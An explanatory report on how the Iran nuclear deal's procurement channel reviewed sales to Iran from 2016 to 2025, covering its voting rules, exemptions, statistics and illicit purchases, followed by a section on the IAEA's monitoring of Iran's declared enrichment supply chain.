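The working group had up to 30 working days to consider a proposed export. Before day 30, a proposal could pass only if all seven members formally approved it. If nobody had refused by day 30, Annex IV required a recommendation in favour, and the practical arrangements contain the same rule. Albright and Stricker are right that silence counted as approval, but they say it did so after 20 days, or 30 with an extension. The practical arrangements do not cover a member that had neither answered nor asked for an extension by day 20. The proposal presumably stayed open until day 30, since Annex IV gave the group that long in any case.

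Once a member had refused a sale, the recommendation was negative if fewer than two members asked for a referral or if the Joint Commission could not reach consensus. If the Council then took no action, the Joint Commission's recommendation stood.

Without the day-30 rule, a government could have blocked sales to Iran by not responding to proposals, without ever giving a reason. Iran had accepted limits on its programme partly in return for a legal way to make such purchases. The UN Security Council had also asked the Joint Commission to review proposals "with a view to recommending approval" where they were consistent with the deal.

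Critics disagreed about whether the procedure would be too slow or too fast. The Wisconsin Project's *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions about Iran Deal* said officials at each level of the bureaucracy might stall. Officials from the six powers told Albright and Stricker that the deadlines left each of their agencies between one and five days to examine a proposal. It can take much longer to establish whether an Iranian trading company has ties to the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that runs Iran's missile programme. Albright and Stricker wanted to lengthen the review by several weeks. They advised the United States and the European members, in the meantime, to refuse any sale they had not had time to investigate.

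A single refusal was enough to block a sale. The refusing government did not have to prove anything, and the exporter could apply again with more information. Silence could let a bad sale through only if all six powers failed to object. The Wisconsin Project feared this would happen if too many requests overloaded the agencies, but the channel received few requests.

### Seven votes and Iran's seat

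Six powers and Iran voted on sales in the working group. The EU's Coordinator had no vote. Any of the seven could block a sale by objecting, which made the group acceptable to governments that did not trust one another's judgement. The United States could block a sale it thought dangerous. Russia and China could also block sales by Western firms, though they had less reason to do so.

Iran's vote could block a purchase but could not force one through. Iran could have used it to stop one of its own companies from importing something without authorisation. More often, the seat must have been useful because it let Iran hear objections and answer them. With the support of one other member, Iran could also refer a refused sale to the Joint Commission. But the member that had refused sat there too, and approval again required consensus, so a referral could only bring a second discussion and some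 pressure to give reasons. Under Annex IV, the refusing government was supposed to provide relevant information, "taking into account the need to protect confidential information", which allowed intelligence agencies to keep their sources secret.

The negotiators could have kept Iran out of decisions on sales. Project Alpha's *An architecture for controlling nuclear-related trade with Iran* (2015), published at King's College London three months before the deal, proposed leaving those decisions to a Security Council committee. Independent experts would have advised the committee and investigated violations. The IAEA would have confirmed that Iran needed each item intended for nuclear use, and the parties to the deal would have dealt only with disputes. This would have preserved the investigators that the final deal abolished, but Iran would have faced a body very like the 1737 Committee,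 which it had never accepted. According to the Wisconsin Project, Iran's negotiators had demanded an end to both that committee and its panel of experts.

The Security Council was part of the procedure because the deal bound only its parties. Countries such as Japan and the United Arab Emirates had no obligations to the Joint Commission, but as UN members they had to obey the Council. The Council's own review was light. Under the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016), any Council member could ask for a vote to reject a recommendation and was expected to explain why. To reject it, the Council then had to adopt a resolution within the five working days, which takes nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. All five permanent members also sat on the working group, where they could have blocked a sale before it reached the Council with a favourable recommendation.

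The working group was therefore where a government could stop a sale. The United States lost its vote there when it left the deal in May 2018. The group continued under the same procedures, according to the Joint Commission report that accompanies *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (Sekeris, 2025). To block a sale after leaving, the United States had to persuade a remaining member to refuse it, or win a Security Council vote that Russia or China could veto.

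### Confidentiality

A proposal named a firm's customer, described its product and sometimes gave the price. The officials who read it came from countries whose own firms might be selling the same machines, and an exporter that expected a rival to see its offer would have had good reason to avoid the channel. The Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group* committed the parties not to take commercial advantage of what they read. The Coordinator marked the papers "PWG in Confidence". At the UN, the Secretary-General's rules for sensitive information applied to proposals (Oyarzun Marchesi (2016), in *Letter dated 25 July 2016 from the Security Council Facilitator*).

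Secrecy also made the decisions hard to scrutinise. The Wisconsin Project warned in 2016 that requests, recommendations and Council decisions might all remain unpublished, whereas the Panel of Experts had publicised illicit Iranian purchases. The Joint Commission reported to the Council every six months, and the UN published those reports. But the details of the proposals stayed confidential, so outsiders could count the approvals but couldn't tell whether any of them was a mistake.

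### Certificates and checks on use

Each proposal needed an end-use certificate stating what the goods were for and where they would be. The buyer and an Iranian authority both signed it. The authority was the Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade for the car maker's measuring machine, and the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran for a purchase by the nuclear programme. It promised that Iran would not use the goods for weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, and would not pass them on within the country without the exporting state's consent.

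The certificate was a promise from the government under suspicion, so it was weak evidence that the goods would stay where they should. Albright and Stricker pointed out that Iran had used the car, oil and dental industries as fronts for military and nuclear purchases. The certificate was more useful as a record, because it tied a specific machine to an address. If someone checked and the machine was missing, the Iranian state could not easily blame a rogue company, because the state itself had signed the false statement.

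Who could inspect an item on site depended partly on which list it was on. The IAEA's role in reviewing a proposed sale depended on the item's intended use.

| | Part 1 (nuclear) item for the nuclear programme | Dual-use item for the nuclear programme | Dual-use item for civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian signatory | Atomic Energy Organisation | Atomic Energy Organisation | Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade |
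| IAEA receives the proposal | Yes | Yes | No |
| IAEA learns of the delivery | Within ten days | Within ten days | Within ten days |
| Right to check under the channel's rules | IAEA and exporting state | Exporting state | Exporting state |

The IAEA could also attend the working group's meetings as an observer when the proposed use was nuclear. It knew the declared plants and could judge whether a purchase made sense there. It had no comparable knowledge of car factories, and Iran had an obvious interest in keeping nuclear inspectors out of ordinary industry. But Annex B required the exporting state to notify the agency within ten days of supplying any listed item, so inspectors could at least learn that a measuring machine had gone to a car maker.

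Germany was responsible for checking that machine. As the exporting state, it had to have obtained a right to verify the machine's use and location, and had to be "in a position to exercise effectively" that right. Germany and Iran had to settle the practical details between themselves, and Germany could ask the Joint Commission for experts. Iran probably found this easier to accept than visits by any government that asked, and the seller knew the machine best.

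This arrangement was weak because the selling state was allowed to check but not required to. It also had a commercial interest in the trade continuing, and little to gain from finding a violation by its own customer. By mid-2017, Albright and Stricker knew of no reported visit by any exporting state. They doubted that China would be diligent and proposed letting every member of the working group inspect dual-use goods. Project Alpha had wanted to give the task to the IAEA, which already had inspectors in Iran. Either change would have allowed someone other than the seller to check. Iran would have had to admit more foreigners to more factories, and the negotiators did not obtain that.

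### Sales that needed no approval

Some transfers skipped the review. Three projects had been exempt from the old bans while Iran prepared for Implementation Day, and they stayed exempt from the channel afterwards:

- converting two groups of centrifuges at Fordow to produce stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of elements with uses in medicine and industry
- exporting enriched uranium above the 300 kg limit in return for natural uranium
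- rebuilding the Arak reactor to the agreed design

As before, the supplying state had to give ten days' notice and secure the right to check the goods. It also had to tell the IAEA about listed items within ten days of supplying them. The other members of the Joint Commission learned of the transfer but had no vote on it.

Sales for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and low-enriched fuel, had an even easier route because the supplier could notify the Council up to ten days afterwards. This exemption covered reactor equipment, uranium already assembled into fuel, and dual-use goods exclusively for such reactors. Most of this trade was Russian supply to the Bushehr power plant. The 2006 sanctions had already exempted light-water reactor equipment, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

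Albright and Stricker had little objection to the Bushehr exemption but thought those for Fordow and Arak were a mistake. They reported that Russia had pressed for these two with Chinese help, and that Russia and China were doing the work at both sites. The exemptions removed American and European control over goods for some of the most sensitive sites in the programme. An Iranian delegation had already visited Russia to discuss isotope production, and Albright and Stricker feared that Iranian engineers could learn things on such visits that would also help them enrich uranium. They doubted that Russia and China would report everything, and wanted any member of the working group to be able to block a transfer.

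As the Washington Institute explained, the case for the exemptions is that all three projects made a bomb harder to build. A veto over each shipment would have let one government delay work that all the governments had asked Iran to do.

The objection is stronger for Fordow than for Arak. Under Annex IV, the Joint Commission had to approve the final design of the Arak reactor and its fuel before construction, so the United States and the Europeans already had a say in what the parts were for. At Fordow, where the equipment was centrifuges, they were entitled only to advance information about the projects. Requiring a vote only on technology transfers to Fordow would have addressed most of the concern with little disruption to the other work.

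The drafters meant all sales to move to advance notice eventually. If the IAEA had reached its Broader Conclusion before October 2025, the approval requirement would have ended immediately, and suppliers outside the existing exemptions would have had to give only ten working days' notice. The IAEA never reached that conclusion. In the channel's final months, states used only the exemptions, sending the Council six notifications and no new proposals, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025).

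## What the procurement channel handled and what bypassed it

Only five states used the procurement channel. They submitted 52 proposals for sales to Iran, and the Security Council approved 37, according to the United Nations' *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024). (The Facilitator was a Council member who oversaw Resolution 2231 for the Council.) Five proposals failed, and the exporting states withdrew the other ten. The last proposal came no later than 2023, although the channel stayed open until September 2025.

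### Proposals and decisions, 2016 to 2025

The table combines the half-yearly reports of the Joint Commission and the Facilitator. It lists each decision under the period in which it was made, so some decisions concern proposals from the previous period.

| Period | New proposals | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
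| July to December 2016 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| December 2016 to June 2017 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| June to December 2017 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| December 2017 to June 2018 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| June to December 2018 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| December 2018 to June 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| June to December 2019 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2019 to December 2023 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| December 2023 to May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
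| Total | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The figures for 2019 to 2023 are the final totals minus the earlier rows. At least four of the eight proposals in that period had arrived by December 2020, judging by the United Nations' *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2020).

Use of the channel grew until the first half of 2018, when three states submitted 13 proposals. Only 15 more came in the following seven years, but the working group kept meeting. It had met 49 times by December 2019 and 99 times by May 2025, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025). It had at most eight new proposals to consider in those last 50 meetings.

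Up to mid-2019, the Council approved every proposal the Joint Commission recommended for approval, and no others. These included at least five sales approved after the United States had left the working group and could object only in the Council.

Of the 42 proposals that reached a decision, 37 succeeded, or 88 percent. This rate may overstate how lenient the channel was, because it leaves out sales that governments discouraged before anyone submitted a proposal. Some of the ten withdrawn proposals might also have been refused had they gone to a decision.

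### Goods and buyers

Albright and Stricker obtained details of the first 16 proposals, which four states had submitted by mid-June 2017. About two thirds came from Germany, and some of those seem to have covered equipment that the German government had refused to license before the deal.

The goods included machine tools, frequency changers, capacitors, carbon fibre and a plunger pump, all of which have ordinary uses. A frequency changer controls the speed of an electric motor, which may drive a conveyor belt or a centrifuge. Some capacitors are used in commercial mining and can also help detonate a nuclear weapon.

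Six of the 16 proposals named the car industry as the user, and two named the oil and gas industry. Makers of aluminium cans, medicines, dental products and cement accounted for one each. Three were for display or demonstration, including, it seems, the first proposal, which the exporting state withdrew after five weeks. The Joint Commission later confirmed that goods entering Iran only temporarily still needed the full procedure and an Iranian certificate, though it promised to try to process exhibition goods faster.

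Only one of the 16 was for the nuclear industry. Russia wanted to send Iran yellowcake, a concentrate of natural uranium, as payment for heavy water. The deal limited Iran's stock of heavy water and required it to offer the surplus abroad, so selling to Russia helped Iran comply. The United Nations' *Second six-month report of the Facilitator* (2017) lists a proposal for an item on the Part 1 list that reached the Council on 15 November 2016 and was approved on 28 December. This was almost certainly the Russian proposal.

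Kazakhstan considered a much larger uranium sale, which would have supplied Iran with 950 tonnes of natural uranium. That amount contains more than six tonnes of uranium-235, although Iran would have had to enrich the uranium before using it in a weapon. Albright and Stricker's sources told them that the six powers advised Kazakhstan not to submit the proposal because they would not approve it. Kazakhstan took the advice, so the largest purchase known to have been considered for the channel failed without a vote. It is not among the working group's five refusals, which therefore understate how strict the group was.

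### How US sanctions discouraged sellers

The United States left the working group on 9 May 2018 and had reimposed its own sanctions by November. Sellers could still get UN approval, but American secondary sanctions penalise foreign companies for dealing with Iran, and a company with a large American business could lose far more in the United States than it would earn from selling Iran one machine. Lincy and Mairson (2019), in *Iranian Nuclear Procurement Faces U.S. Maximum Pressure*, noted that the United States had sanctioned many of the industries that bought through the channel.

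Lincy and Mairson also thought the procedure itself deterred exporters. As a permanent member of the Security Council, the United States could still see each proposal, including the exporter's name. An exporter that followed the rules therefore identified itself to the government most likely to punish it. They did not name any company that gave up a sale for this reason, but the number of new proposals fell from 13 to five, then two, then none in successive half-years.

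Sanctions also affected trade that needed no approval. The United States had issued waivers that exempted certain projects under the deal from its sanctions. The United Nations' *Seventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (2019) records that it ended several of them on 3 May 2019. Companies now risked sanctions if they helped expand the Bushehr power plant beyond its existing reactor, or took Iran's enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium. The exchange helped Iran stay below its 300 kg limit on enriched uranium, so the United States was threatening to sanction companies for helping Iran comply with the deal. It kept the waivers for Arak, Fordow and the existing Bushehr reactor, but issued them for 90 days at a time instead of 180.

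Russia called the threat against lawful exporters "unprecedented". Its letter, the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 11 de junio de 2019 dirigida al Secretario General* (2019), included a draft decision for the working group. Under the draft, members would ignore American opinions on proposals, report any American pressure, and give exporters access to national laws that shield companies from foreign sanctions. Six months later, the United Nations' *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2019) repeated almost word for word the draft's promise to use "all available means" to keep the channel working. The draft had condemned the United States, but the report expressed only "regret" and offered exporters no specific protection.

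Sanctions explain the fall after 2018 better than they explain the low numbers before it. *The JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2017), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), summarises a panel discussion that the center hosted in Vienna with King's College London in June 2017. There, Iran's representative on the working group, Behzad Saberi, gave other reasons for the low numbers. He said that governments, companies and banks needed time to learn the new procedure, and that commercial deals took time to negotiate. Iranian factories had also learned during years of sanctions to make the restricted goods themselves or to change their production lines to do without them. Saberi also blamed governments and interest groups that still wanted pressure on Iran for making companies nervous.

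### Why an unapproved purchase was suspicious

Because a lawful route existed, buying listed carbon fibre without approval was itself a violation, unless an exemption applied. An investigator who found unapproved fibre did not have to prove that it was going to a centrifuge workshop.

The channel could also help investigators decide which purchases to pursue, provided that honest buyers used it. Suppose that Iranian buyers import 100 listed machines in a year, and that five of them go to a secret workshop, which never applies for approval. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the other 95:

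| Situation | Civilian machines with approval | Machines without approval | Share of unapproved machines that are for the secret workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | 0 | 100 | 5 percent |
| Channel in wide use | 90 | 10 | 50 percent |
| Channel in little use | 20 | 80 | about 6 percent |

American sanctions pushed Iran towards the last row of the table. An Iranian car maker whose German supplier no longer dared to apply for approval might turn to a smuggler. By discouraging lawful sales, the United States probably made unlawful nuclear purchases harder to pick out.

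The rule had other gaps. Many materials are on the list only above a certain strength or purity, so investigators may need a laboratory test to know whether a shipment required approval. Iran could also ask for forbidden goods without violating the rule. Albright and Stricker reported two cases in which the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran sought sensitive nuclear materials or facilities beyond its needs. In both, a government noticed and made clear it would refuse the export. Albright and Stricker suspected that Iran was testing which suppliers were careless. If a forbidden item did arrive, there was no procedure to make Iran return it.

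### Nuclear-related purchases outside the channel

In January 2017 the UN's political chief, Jeffrey Feltman, told the Security Council that the UN had received no report of nuclear-related sales that broke the resolution, and knew of none from public sources, according to UN News' *At Security Council, top UN political official outlines status of resolution* (2017). But the United Arab Emirates had seized one such shipment on its way to Iran in May 2016. It seized three more in 2017 and did not tell the UN about any of the four until April 2018. For nearly two years, the lack of reports to the UN was therefore weak evidence that no such shipments were being sent.

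The four shipments contained 40 pieces of tungsten, ten capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer, which analyses the composition of a sample. Emirati officials concluded from the declared specifications or specialised tests that all of these were on the dual-use list, according to The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report on Security Council Resolution 2231*. The seizures are good evidence that someone tried to bypass the channel, but the final user is not clear from them. Lincy and Mostatabi (2018), in *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel*, found no sign that the UN had asked to examine the goods.

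Also in April 2018, the United States reported that larger shipments had reached Iran, with at least 500 tonnes of aluminium alloys in 2016 and 2017 and some carbon fibre in 2017. Both materials can be used in centrifuge rotors if they are the right grade. UN officials spent months questioning the supplier and transit countries but could not confirm that the shipments had needed approval. They relied on those countries' answers and did not inspect the materials.

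Both sides had a stake in this dispute. The supplier countries would have had to admit that they had breached their own obligations, and the United States was weeks away from leaving the deal. Without a test of the metal, the largest alleged evasion of the channel remains unproven.

Germany's domestic intelligence service, quoted by Lincy and Mairson, found that Iranian attempts at illicit buying in Germany were still at a high level in 2015, particularly for goods with nuclear uses. For 2018 the service found fewer signs of buying for the nuclear programme. This is the best evidence that illicit nuclear purchasing declined under the deal, and it comes from the country that used the channel most in its early years. It does not show that the channel caused the decline, because Iran was also running far fewer centrifuges and needed fewer parts, and some buyers may have moved to countries with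 less watchful authorities.

### Missile purchases

The evidence of missile-related buying is stronger, but missile goods needed separate approval from the Council, and the procurement working group had no part in that decision. No state had applied for this approval by mid-2018. Russia applied in August 2019 to sell electron accelerators for scanning vehicles for drugs. The United Nations' *Letter dated 10 June 2021 from the Permanent Representative* (2021) shows that nearly two years later Russia was still insisting that the sale had gone through because nobody had formally objected in time.

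Iranian missile buyers mostly bypassed the procurement channel. The intelligence office of the German state of Baden-Württemberg reported that in 2016 Iran was trying hard to speed up its missile development and needed precision manufacturing equipment. A later report from the same office described attempts to buy software, vacuum technology and measuring devices in Germany. Front companies placed the orders and sent the goods through China, Malaysia, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. Albright and Stricker write that senior Iranian officials openly said they would ignore the ban on missile imports.

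The deal did not cover missiles, so these purchases do not show that Iran was cheating on its nuclear limits. But they did make the channel less useful for detecting cheating. A precision machine tool can be on the nuclear dual-use list even if the buyer wants it for rockets, and a missile factory had no realistic chance of getting approval to buy one. Missile buyers therefore kept their smuggling routes, which a secret nuclear workshop could also have used.

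### The critics and the officials

Albright and Stricker published their main criticisms in mid-2017, at about the time of the Vienna discussion, objecting that officials had too little time to investigate buyers. At the discussion, Erik Marzolf of the UN Secretariat said that reviews had taken between 42 and 58 calendar days and that the channel had handled every proposal on time. Finishing reviews on time does not show that officials had long enough to investigate buyers.

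The low number of proposals is a better answer to the criticism. Even in its busiest half-year, the working group received only about one every two weeks, so national agencies were hardly overwhelmed. The criticism still holds for buyers whose ownership takes months to trace, because a light caseload does not shorten that work much.

The lack of any reported end-use check was weak evidence of neglect in mid-2017, because the Council had approved the first sales only in November 2016 and some buyers may not yet have installed their machines. Later evidence did not settle the matter. The Joint Commission's half-yearly reports count meetings and proposals but not visits to Iranian factories. The officials in Vienna discussed certificates, but VCDNP's summary does not mention any of them describing a visit. The lack of reported checks remains the most serious of the three criticisms, because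 the certificates were only promises.

Albright and Stricker also accused Russia of obstruction, relying largely on unnamed officials from the six powers. In one minor example, Russia had opposed a compulsory electronic form, so states could keep emailing scanned documents. Albright and Stricker accepted that this was manageable while there were few proposals. Russia's attempt to delete the records of past refusals was more serious, because reviewers with little time needed that information.

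Saberi, by contrast, praised the group's "positive working spirit", and the EU's coordinator, Klemen Polak, thought the channel was working properly, though both men helped to run it. By 2019 Russia was defending the channel against American pressure, which suggests it did not want to destroy it. Russia more likely wanted a channel that put few obstacles in the way of trade with Iran.

### What so few cases can prove

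Hostile governments decided on sensitive sales together. By December 2017, the working group, in which Iran and the United States both voted, had approved 16 of the 24 proposals submitted and refused three, and the exporting states had withdrawn the other five, according to the United Nations' *Fourth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2017). No member objected to every proposal, though any of them could have paralysed the group by doing so.

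It is much harder to show that the approved goods stayed where they belonged. If each approved sale carried an 8 percent risk of diversion, the chance of 37 sales in a row without one would be 0.92^37, or about one in twenty. So even if inspectors had visited every buyer and found everything in place, they could not have ruled out a risk of nearly 8 percent for the next sale. Nobody has published checks nearly that complete. Even a few diversions could matter, because a secret workshop might need only a few good machines.

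The low count could reflect widespread smuggling around the channel, or honest buyers making few proposals because, if Saberi was right, Iranian industry had learned to do without the listed goods. To tell these apart, someone would have had to compare the approvals with what Iranian factories were importing, using customs records, seizures and visits. The UN's Panel of Experts might have done part of that work, but the parties had agreed to abolish it.

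## Monitoring the declared nuclear programme

The procurement channel covered what Iran bought abroad. IAEA inspectors in Iran monitored the centrifuges and uranium that the country produced itself, tracking the uranium from the ore mills to the stores of enriched material. Their work left a much fuller record than the checks on imported goods did.

### The supply-line argument

Iran had begun building the Fordow enrichment plant without telling the IAEA, so the negotiators had to assume it might try again. Inspectors cannot search a whole country for one building, but they can track the things that such a building would need. President Obama argued in an August 2015 speech that to cheat, Iran "would need a secret source for every single aspect of its program" (United States Institute of Peace, *Obama Defends Nuclear Deal*). The Obama administration (2015) had said in April that inspectors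 would have access to the entire supply chain.

An enrichment plant needs uranium hexafluoride and centrifuges. The uranium hexafluoride comes from a conversion plant, which needs uranium from a mill. The centrifuges need rotors, which come from a workshop with special machines. If inspectors can account for the output of every declared mill, conversion plant and workshop, Iran cannot divert any of it without leaving a gap in the accounts. To supply a secret enrichment plant without leaving that gap, Iran would also have to build a secret mill, conversion plant and workshop.

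Suppose Iran needed four secret sites and each had an even chance of staying hidden. If those chances were independent, all four would stay hidden only one time in 16. The numbers are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic from the inspectors' point of view, because a state that hides one site well has probably learned how to hide the others.

Hibbs and Persbo thought a separate, hidden supply chain was the more likely danger. They pointed out that states seeking nuclear weapons have mostly avoided using inspected plants to make them.

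The argument depends on a complete starting inventory. If Iran had hidden a stock of rotors before January 2016, it could have used those instead of making new ones in a secret workshop. The IAEA confirmed on Implementation Day that Iran had supplied an initial list of its rotors and that inspectors had been able to count and number them (*Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2016). Counting could confirm that the listed rotors existed, but not that Iran had listed all of them.

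### From the mill to the enrichment hall

Inspectors relied heavily on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or moved a machine since the last visit, but does not stop them from doing so. The deal also allowed electronic seals, which transmit their status to inspectors elsewhere on the site. Cameras record what happens around the equipment between visits. Together these records give the agency continuity of knowledge, so an inspector who counts 100 sealed machines in March can be fairly confident that there were still 100 in April. If there is a gap in the records, inspectors can count the machines again, but they cannot tell how many Iran made and took away in the meantime.

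The chain starts with uranium ore concentrate, the yellowcake that mills extract from ore. Iran had to give the IAEA the information it needed to verify production and stocks, including any imported concentrate. Seals and cameras then let inspectors check that all of it went to the conversion plant at Isfahan. This arrangement was to last 25 years, longer than any other in the deal.

Iran turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride at Isfahan. Inspectors already kept accounts of the uranium there under the safeguards agreement. The deal also let them compare what left the mills with what arrived at Isfahan.

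The deal's monitoring of centrifuge production concentrated on two parts that are hard to make, rotor tubes and bellows (flexible joints between sections of a rotor). The deal required Iran to report every change in its inventory of both for 20 years. Iran also had to declare the machines that make these parts and let the IAEA monitor them continuously. Inspectors sampled and tested the carbon fibre that Iran used for rotors, and kept it under seals and cameras.

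The deal left Iran with thousands of surplus centrifuges, which it stored in a hall at Natanz. It could take one out only to replace a broken machine of the same type, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. The agency reported 48 such withdrawals in November 2016 and 124 the following February (IAEA, 2017). Without this rule, Iran could have built up a reserve of working machines by falsely claiming breakages. The IAEA was to monitor the store for 15 years.

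For the same 15 years, inspectors could enter the enrichment halls at Natanz every day if they asked. They also had daily access to Fordow, where they checked that Iran was producing only stable isotopes and had brought in no uranium. Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors, give them long-term visas and provide working space at the sites. It would "generally" allow inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, so it had no duty to admit Americans.

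The chain ended with the stockpile of enriched uranium, which inspectors measured against the 300 kg limit. They also measured heavy water, which is used in some reactors that can produce plutonium. Iran had to report how much heavy water it held and produced, and let the agency visit the production plant on request.

The later stages had shorter time limits, so the supply-line argument would still have applied for a while after the main limits on enrichment ended in 2031. The IAEA would have kept tracking each new rotor for five more years and the ore concentrate for ten.

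### The online enrichment monitor

Before the deal, inspectors checked enrichment by taking gas samples and shipping them to laboratories in Austria. The results took three weeks or longer. For Natanz, the IAEA installed a device on the pipes to measure enrichment continuously.

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a particular energy, and a detector beside the pipe counts them. A high count could mean highly enriched gas or a lot of gas, so the device also uses the gas's temperature and pressure to estimate its density. The enrichment level is proportional to the gamma count divided by the density.

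Sealed boxes hold the detector and the computer, and a special paint shows whether anyone has tampered with them. The computer encrypts the data, and the system can run on batteries if the power fails. The agency kept taking some samples because laboratory results are more precise.

The pressure reading is a possible weakness because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it generally comes from instruments that the plant's operator controls. If Iran were secretly enriching to 20 percent, it would have to make the pressure appear more than five times as high as it was for the device to show 3.67 percent. The readings would then imply far more gas than was reaching the cylinders at the end of the pipe, and weighing the cylinders would reveal the deception. This weakness may not have existed at Natanz, where, according to the IAEA, all of the system's components, including its sensors,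 were inside sealed enclosures.

American government laboratories developed the device and transferred it to the IAEA, according to the US Department of Energy. Iran thus had equipment developed by its main adversary running inside its most sensitive plant, though under IAEA control. One of those laboratories, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has since built a prototype of a more accurate successor (PNNL, 2026).

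### A material-balance example

A centrifuge plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so all the uranium that goes in as feed must come out as either enriched product or waste, which contains less uranium-235 than the feed. The same is true of the uranium-235 alone. Inspectors can therefore check whether the total uranium and the uranium-235 in the feed each match the combined amounts in the product and waste.

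Suppose that Iran declares 1,000 kg of natural uranium as feed, a product at 3.67 percent and waste at 0.3 percent. The amount of product follows from the three percentages:

product = 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (3.67 − 0.3) = 122 kg

| | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,000 kg | 0.711 percent | 7.11 kg |
| Product | 122 kg | 3.67 percent | 4.48 kg |
| Waste | 878 kg | 0.3 percent | 2.63 kg |
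| Product and waste together | 1,000 kg | | 7.11 kg |

If the operator secretly removes 10 kg of product, inspectors weigh 112 kg of product and 878 kg of waste. The total is 990 kg, so 10 kg is missing.

A cleverer operator might add 10 kg of natural uranium to the waste to restore the weight. The total would again be 1,000 kg, but it would contain only 6.81 kg of uranium-235, 0.3 kg less than it should, so inspectors need to know the enrichment level as well as the weight. The operator would also need 10 kg of natural uranium that was not in the accounts.

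The balance cannot catch an operator who brings in undeclared feed, enriches it at night and takes away both the product and the waste. Nothing declared is missing, so both sums come out right. Inspectors therefore need to know what happens between their measurements. Daily access and cameras help, because someone has to connect and remove the extra cylinders, which inspectors or cameras could see. The American technical report *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe* describes combining the monitor with scales that continuously weigh the cylinders. Even if all these measures failed, the operator would still need a secret source of uranium hexafluoride, which would require a secret mill and conversion plant.

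Measurements are never exact. If the typical error were 2 kg in each 1,000 kg of feed, a loss of 10 kg would stand out, but a loss of 1 kg would not. But repeated small thefts would have been a slow way to get enough material for a bomb, because even the whole permitted stock was too small for one. Hibbs and Persbo estimated that cheating this way at plants as small as Iran's would take many years, if not decades.

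Uranium also collects in pipes and machinery, and someone has to decide how much of it counts towards Iran's stockpile limit. In early 2016 Iran said it could recover 20 to 40 kg of enriched uranium from the process lines of a fuel-powder plant at Isfahan, between 10 and 20 percent of all it was allowed to hold. Iran and the IAEA were still discussing the quantity that November, according to the agency's report. The Joint Commission eventually set the rules for calculating the stockpile, so a technical question became one for the parties to the deal to decide.

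### Which agreement each measure came from

*Inspections and Monitoring*, a guide to the deal, divides the system into three tiers: the safeguards agreement, the Additional Protocol, and measures unique to the deal. Inspectors could use all three in a single visit, but Iran's obligations under each differed. The safeguards agreement binds Iran as long as it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran applied the protocol only provisionally, and the deal described its own measures as voluntary.

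| Stage | Safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol | Deal alone | Duration of the deal's measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore concentrate | Little beyond reports of imports and exports | Information about mines and mills, and visits | Seals, cameras and full accounts | 25 years |
| Conversion | Uranium accounts and inspections | Wider access to the site | A check that all concentrate arrives there | 25 years |
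| Rotors and bellows | Nothing | Information about workshops, and visits | Numbering of every item and continuous monitoring of the machines | 20 years |
| Stored centrifuges | Very little | Visits to buildings on nuclear sites | Continuous monitoring and replacement one for one | 15 years |
| Enrichment halls | Uranium accounts, inspections and samples | Short-notice access to other buildings on the site | Daily access and the online monitor | 15 years, or longer for the monitor |
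| Enriched uranium | Measurement of the whole declared stock | More information about its use | A limit to compare it with | 15 years |
| Heavy water | Nothing, because it is not nuclear material | Information about the plant, and visits | Monitoring of stocks and output | 15 years for the limit |

Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, told an audience in Copenhagen that the safeguards agreement and the protocol were the core of verification in Iran. In *Reflections on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, he called the protocol "a powerful verification tool". This fairly describes how the agency looks for undeclared nuclear work, but it understates how much the supply-line argument depended on the deal. The protocol allowed an inspector to visit a centrifuge workshop and ask what it made, but only the deal entitled the agency to number each rotor and monitor the machines between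 visits.

If Iran kept only the safeguards agreement, inspectors could still measure the enriched uranium at its declared plants, but they would lose track of how many centrifuges it was making and where it kept the spare ones. The Arms Control Association points out that if some enriched uranium goes missing while centrifuges are unaccounted for, Iran may have both the material and the means to enrich it further. The measures against a secret plant were thus the ones that Iran could most easily end. It ended them in February 2021 and removed the last of the deal's cameras in 2022.

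The negotiators had few ways to avoid this. They could have insisted that Iran ratify the protocol at the start, but that would not have covered the numbering of rotors, which no general treaty requires. For that, Iran would have had to accept a permanent obligation that no other state had.

### What inspectors found, 2016 to 2018

From Implementation Day in January 2016, the IAEA reported every quarter to its board and the Security Council. By March 2018 inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran, twice as many as in 2013, according to the IAEA. That is about eight inspectors in the country on an average day. They had placed some 2,000 seals, and their cameras in Iran produced about half of all the surveillance images the agency collected worldwide. World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation* reports that since Implementation Day inspectors had visited more than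 190 buildings and made more than 60 "complementary accesses", the protocol's term for visits beyond routine inspections.

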